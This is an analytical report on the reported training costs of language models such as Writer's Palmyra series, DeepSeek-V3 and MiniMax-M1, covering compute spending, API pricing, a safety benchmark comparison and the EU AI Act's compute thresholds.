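Writer attributes the low cost to its synthetic data, which AlShikh argued reduced the need for massive datasets. For a dense model, 450 billion tokens would have to train it as well as the 3 trillion that the Chinchilla rule recommends, so each token would have to be as useful as 6.7 ordinary ones. The largest speedups in the rewriting experiments described earlier were about that size, but weak comparison data probably accounted for much of them. Palmyra X5 is also some evidence against this explanation, because Writer trained it on nearly nine times as many tokens, which would be surprising if the company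 had already learned to train a strong model on 450 billion. Writer also told the index that the synthetic data in Palmyra X5 was mainly for fine-tuning, and using it that way would leave the cost of pretraining about the same.

The $700,000 figure would be much easier to believe if the model were sparse. If Palmyra X 004 had the same proportion of active parameters as Palmyra X5, it would use only about 16 billion parameters per token, and $700,000 would buy roughly 4 trillion tokens of training, or 2 trillion at half the assumed speed. Writer clearly knew how to build such a model by early 2025, but neither VentureBeat's account of Palmyra X 004 nor Krietzberg's mentions sparsity. AlShikh told Krietzberg that the model had around 300 layers and that other developers struggled to go beyond 216, but depth doesn't change the formula's result if the number of parameters stays the same.

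Low computing prices alone can't explain the $700,000 figure. To train a dense model on 3 trillion tokens for that amount, Writer would have needed H100s at 37 cents an hour. Cheah's lowest price for 2024 was $1 an hour. Rental prices kept falling after that, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the low point for one-year contracts at $1.70, in October 2025. Free credits from a cloud provider could have lowered Writer's bill, but the company has not mentioned any.

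Writer would have avoided most of the pretraining if it had started from an existing model, as it did for InstructAdapt-X and Palmyra X6. It told the index that Palmyra X5 was not derived from any other model, but it does not seem to have said whether Palmyra X 004 was. The 300 layers are weak evidence that it was not, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps the structure of its base, as the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* says Palmyra X6 did, and AlShikh said that Writer had changed the standard design to make Palmyra X 004 deeper. Writer could still have reused one of its own earlier models, in which case the $700,000 leaves out the cost of that model.

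The last possibility is that Writer counted only a narrow set of costs. Its figures for Palmyra X5 show how much the definition matters. The launch announcement posted by Amazon (2025) says "just $1 million in GPUs", but Writer later gave the index a total of $7 million to $8 million. The smaller sum is close to the rent on 340,000 GPU-hours, so it probably covers the final run alone. Counting only the final run doesn't solve the problem for Palmyra X 004, though, because the estimate of 450 billion tokens already assumes that the whole $700,000 went to that run. Writer would have had to leave out part of the run, for example by counting only post-training, and nothing in CNBC's description of the money as the cost "to train its latest model, including the data and GPUs" suggests that it did.

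## Do low training costs let smaller companies build near-frontier models?

Several developers besides Writer have reported training a strong model for a few million dollars or less. Their figures suggest that a small company can afford the final training run of a near-frontier model, one somewhat weaker than the best models of its time but able to compete with them for many uses. The company also has to work out how to train such a model, or build on the work of someone who has, and the reported figures mostly exclude that cost.

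### What the reported sums cover

| Model | Date | Reported cost | What the sum covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.576 million | Pretraining, training on longer inputs, post-training | Earlier research and test runs |
| Palmyra X5 | April 2025 | About $1 million | "GPUs", probably for the final run alone | Experiments, staff and other costs |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | $534,700 | One stage of post-training | The base model, further pretraining, fine-tuning |
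| Olmo 3 32B | December 2025 | $2.75 million | Training with a finished recipe | The research behind the recipe |

DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese lab backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the strongest case for cheap training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining cost $5.328 million of the total and post-training about $10,000, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula used earlier gives about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOPs, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion FLOPs per second, which is realistic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated 2.9×10²⁴ FLOPs and 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and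 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Palmyra X5 is a weaker example. The release Amazon posted attributes the low cost to synthetic data, but Writer's later disclosures, discussed above, are inconsistent. At DeepSeek's training speed and GPU rental price, the final run that Writer described would have cost about $1.9 million. The model was also further from the frontier. *Palmyra X5*, Writer's product page, reports 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, and 47% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had reported 76% and 59% for its model four months earlier, though each company ran its own tests, so the gaps are approximate. Palmyra X5 did better on a test of finding repeated requests in a very long conversation, where Writer's page reports 19.1%, close to the 20.25% of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

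MiniMax, another Chinese company, spent its $534,700 on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this took three weeks on 512 chips. Before that, MiniMax had pretrained its earlier 456-billion-parameter model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At the same rent and 400 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, that pretraining would have cost about $3 million, more than five times as much as the reinforcement learning. MiniMax says it strictly avoided synthetic data during pretraining, so the model doesn't support Writer's explanation of low costs.

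The $534,700 covered only M1's reinforcement learning stage, as *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, correctly states. The news article *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model* (Sternlicht, 2025) instead reported it as the computing cost of training M1 and compared it with estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4o.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model, mentions the $2.75 million only briefly and concentrates on how long each stage took, because a single cost figure hides the work around the main run. For example, the team trained four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours to choose one fine-tuning setting. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour, and most of it went on versions the team didn't keep.

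### The cost of finding out what works

A week before Writer released Palmyra X 004, the chatbot company Character.AI said it would stop building large language models because competing had become "insanely expensive". Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that training frontier models was hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget". *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that the company had raised $150 million the year before. Another reason was that Google had hired both founders and about 30 researchers that August.

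Perella's remark and DeepSeek's figure can both be right, because the final training run is a small part of what developers spend on computing. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took research spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, from the companies' IPO documents, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models.

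| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% if that model is excluded. Even so, the $534,700 run accounted for less than 0.4% of MiniMax's research computing for the year.

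Writer may have followed the same pattern. It later reported spending $6 million on computing for Palmyra X5, so a $1 million final run would be about 17% of the total. If the $700,000 for Palmyra X 004 paid only for a final run, and that run's share of the total was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, Writer would have spent roughly $3 million to $7 million on research computing. A startup can afford that, but it is roughly 4 to 10 times the published figure.

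A company behind the frontier can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' outputs, or avoid ideas that have already failed, so there is a good argument that it should need less money and spend a larger share of it on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Building frontier models also keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A model that was near the frontier in 2024 would be far behind it now, so a company that wants to stay close has to keep paying to train new ones.

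Writer also raised $200 million at a $1.9 billion valuation in November 2024, a month after it publicized the $700,000 figure, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Writer Raises Funds at $1.9 Billion Valuation* (2024). This brought its total funding to $326 million. Habib said the money would pay for engineers and salespeople, with the aim of building more advanced models. The round was about 285 times the reported cost of training Palmyra X 004, so the final training run was not Writer's main expense.

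### Did cheap training reach customers?

Writer's product page lists Palmyra X 004 at $5 per million input tokens (the text sent to the model) and $12 per million output tokens (the text it generates). If those were also the launch prices, the model cost more to use than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had cut to $2.50 and $10 in August 2024. Writer's current documentation also lists Palmyra X 004 at $2.50 and $10.

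The last column below shows the cost of a request with 10,000 tokens of input, such as a long document, and 1,000 tokens of output. The August 2026 prices come from a comparison, apparently Writer's own, in SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026).

| Date | Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
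| October 2024 | Palmyra X 004 | $5.00 | $12.00 | 6.2 cents |
| October 2024 | GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 3.5 cents |
| April 2025 | Palmyra X5 | $0.60 | $6.00 | 1.2 cents |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 2.8 cents |
| August 2026 | Palmyra X6 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 2.8 cents |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 3.5 cents |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 4.5 cents |
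| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $15.00 | 6.5 cents |

Palmyra X 004's low training cost did not lead to a lower price for customers. Palmyra X5 was cheaper than GPT-4.1, but Writer's claim that it cost three to four times less per token holds only for input. Its output tokens cost 25% less. Writer charged more for Palmyra X6 than for Palmyra X5, even though it had skipped the most expensive part of training X6.

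Training has little effect on prices because the developer pays for it once, while running the model costs money with every request. Processing a token takes about a third as much computing when running the model as when training it, so if Palmyra X 004 trained on 450 billion tokens, customer use would match the computing used in training after about 1.35 trillion tokens. Output costs more than input because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently.

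VentureBeat reported in April 2025 that Writer had over $50 million in signed contracts. Writer said it spent $1 million on GPUs for Palmyra X5, less than 2% of that amount, so even free training would have allowed only a tiny price cut.

Companies that sell access to other developers' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, don't have to pay for pretraining. Decagon, a software company, estimated that tasks it moved from closed models to Together AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, cost one-fifth to one-seventh as much, according to *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*, a New York Times article republished by The Star. Some of the saving may come from using smaller models, but the developers of closed models also need to recover their research spending, and they charge more when customers will pay it.

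Running costs don't fully explain Writer's prices either. Palmyra X6 uses fewer parameters per token than Palmyra X5 (about 40 billion versus about 50 billion), yet it costs more than three times as much for input. Shetrit told VentureBeat that Writer priced Palmyra X5 low to get customers to adopt agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) quickly, since a high price would invite comparison with the cost of a human worker.

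### Palmyra X6 and another company's pretraining

In August 2026 Writer released Palmyra X6, a flagship model it made by further training Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion total parameters, instead of pretraining its own. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* explains that building a strong model once required developers to run the whole training process themselves, but that post-training an existing model is now often enough if the data is good. Writer wanted a model that was better at using tools over long tasks, and could add that skill to GLM-5.2 with a small set of synthetic examples. The final run used 64 GPUs and went through the data once. The report doesn't give a cost.

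*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists two other models, both with 70 billion parameters, that show how much compute adapting an existing model can save. Apertus, which its developers trained from scratch, took about 6 million GPU-hours. Llama-SEA-LION, which adapts Meta's Llama for Southeast Asian languages, took about 76,000, or roughly one-eightieth as many.

Z.ai and its investors paid for GLM-5.2's pretraining. The $216 million in Denain and Wu's table covers a period that ended a year before the model came out, so it doesn't measure the model's cost, but it gives an idea of the research program behind it. Although Writer saved money, the industry as a whole still had to pay for the pretraining, and companies that build this way depend on others continuing to release their best models.

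Palmyra X6 beat the previous default model in Writer's agent product on all six benchmarks in the technical report. Its average score of 0.765 was also higher than those of the five frontier models tested. SiliconANGLE reported an average of 0.87, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.86, but that average covers nine evaluations, so it isn't comparable with the 0.765. Writer produced all the technical report's scores in its own test system.

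These results don't show how much Writer's training contributed. The report doesn't name the previous default, and a comparison with a different model can't separate the effect of Writer's training from the ability GLM-5.2 already had. That would require comparing Palmyra X6 with unmodified GLM-5.2 on the same six benchmarks. The report does compare the two on truthfulness, where they score almost the same (80.6% and 81.5%), and on safety.

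Writer tested safety with FORTRESS, a set of 500 expert-written prompts designed to elicit dangerous help with subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each prompt has a similar but harmless version that a model should answer. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Dangerous prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 97.2 |
| Palmyra X6 without its system message | 55.4 | 97.4 |
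| Palmyra X6 with its system message | 67.0 | 96.4 |

The system message is a set of standing instructions that Writer's servers add to every request. Without it, Palmyra X6 scored three points below GLM-5.2 on dangerous prompts. Writer calls the results nearly identical, and with 500 prompts the gap could be due to chance. There is no sign that Writer's training made the model itself safer. The model's safeguards come mostly from Z.ai, and the improvement Writer reports comes from the system message, which another operator could leave out.

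### What this means for rules based on compute

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models need the most oversight. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOPs to train, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOPs, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which adds duties to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

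At $2.50 an hour and 400 trillion FLOPs per second, reaching the 10²³ FLOP threshold costs about $170,000 and reaching the 10²⁵ threshold costs about $17 million. Palmyra X 004 used an estimated 4×10²³ FLOPs, which is four times the lower threshold and one twenty-fifth of the higher one. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the higher threshold and matched leading closed models in its developer's tests, so a compute threshold can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently.

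An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time. Article 51 of the Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had not committed to doing so, even though experts and governments had asked for a change. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

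The EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not delay them, according to the law firm Steptoe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Palmyra X 004 is due to be removed from Writer's service and from Bedrock before then, so Writer may never have to publish the summary that could show what the model was trained on.

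Palmyra X6 is too new for that grace period, but a different rule probably exempts Writer from most of the duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for original models that pose a systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

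Writer's training compute was almost certainly far below even the lower limit. The technical report doesn't give the size of the final dataset. If it was about as large as the 608-record mix mentioned earlier, and every record filled the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, training on it once would take about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Training on a dataset a thousand times larger would still be under the limit. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes.

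The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The one-third rule sensibly spares small developers from documenting a model they didn't build. But the compute used in a modification is a poor measure of its effect on safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Under the rule, a company could do that to an open-weight model and sell the result without taking on a provider's duties.
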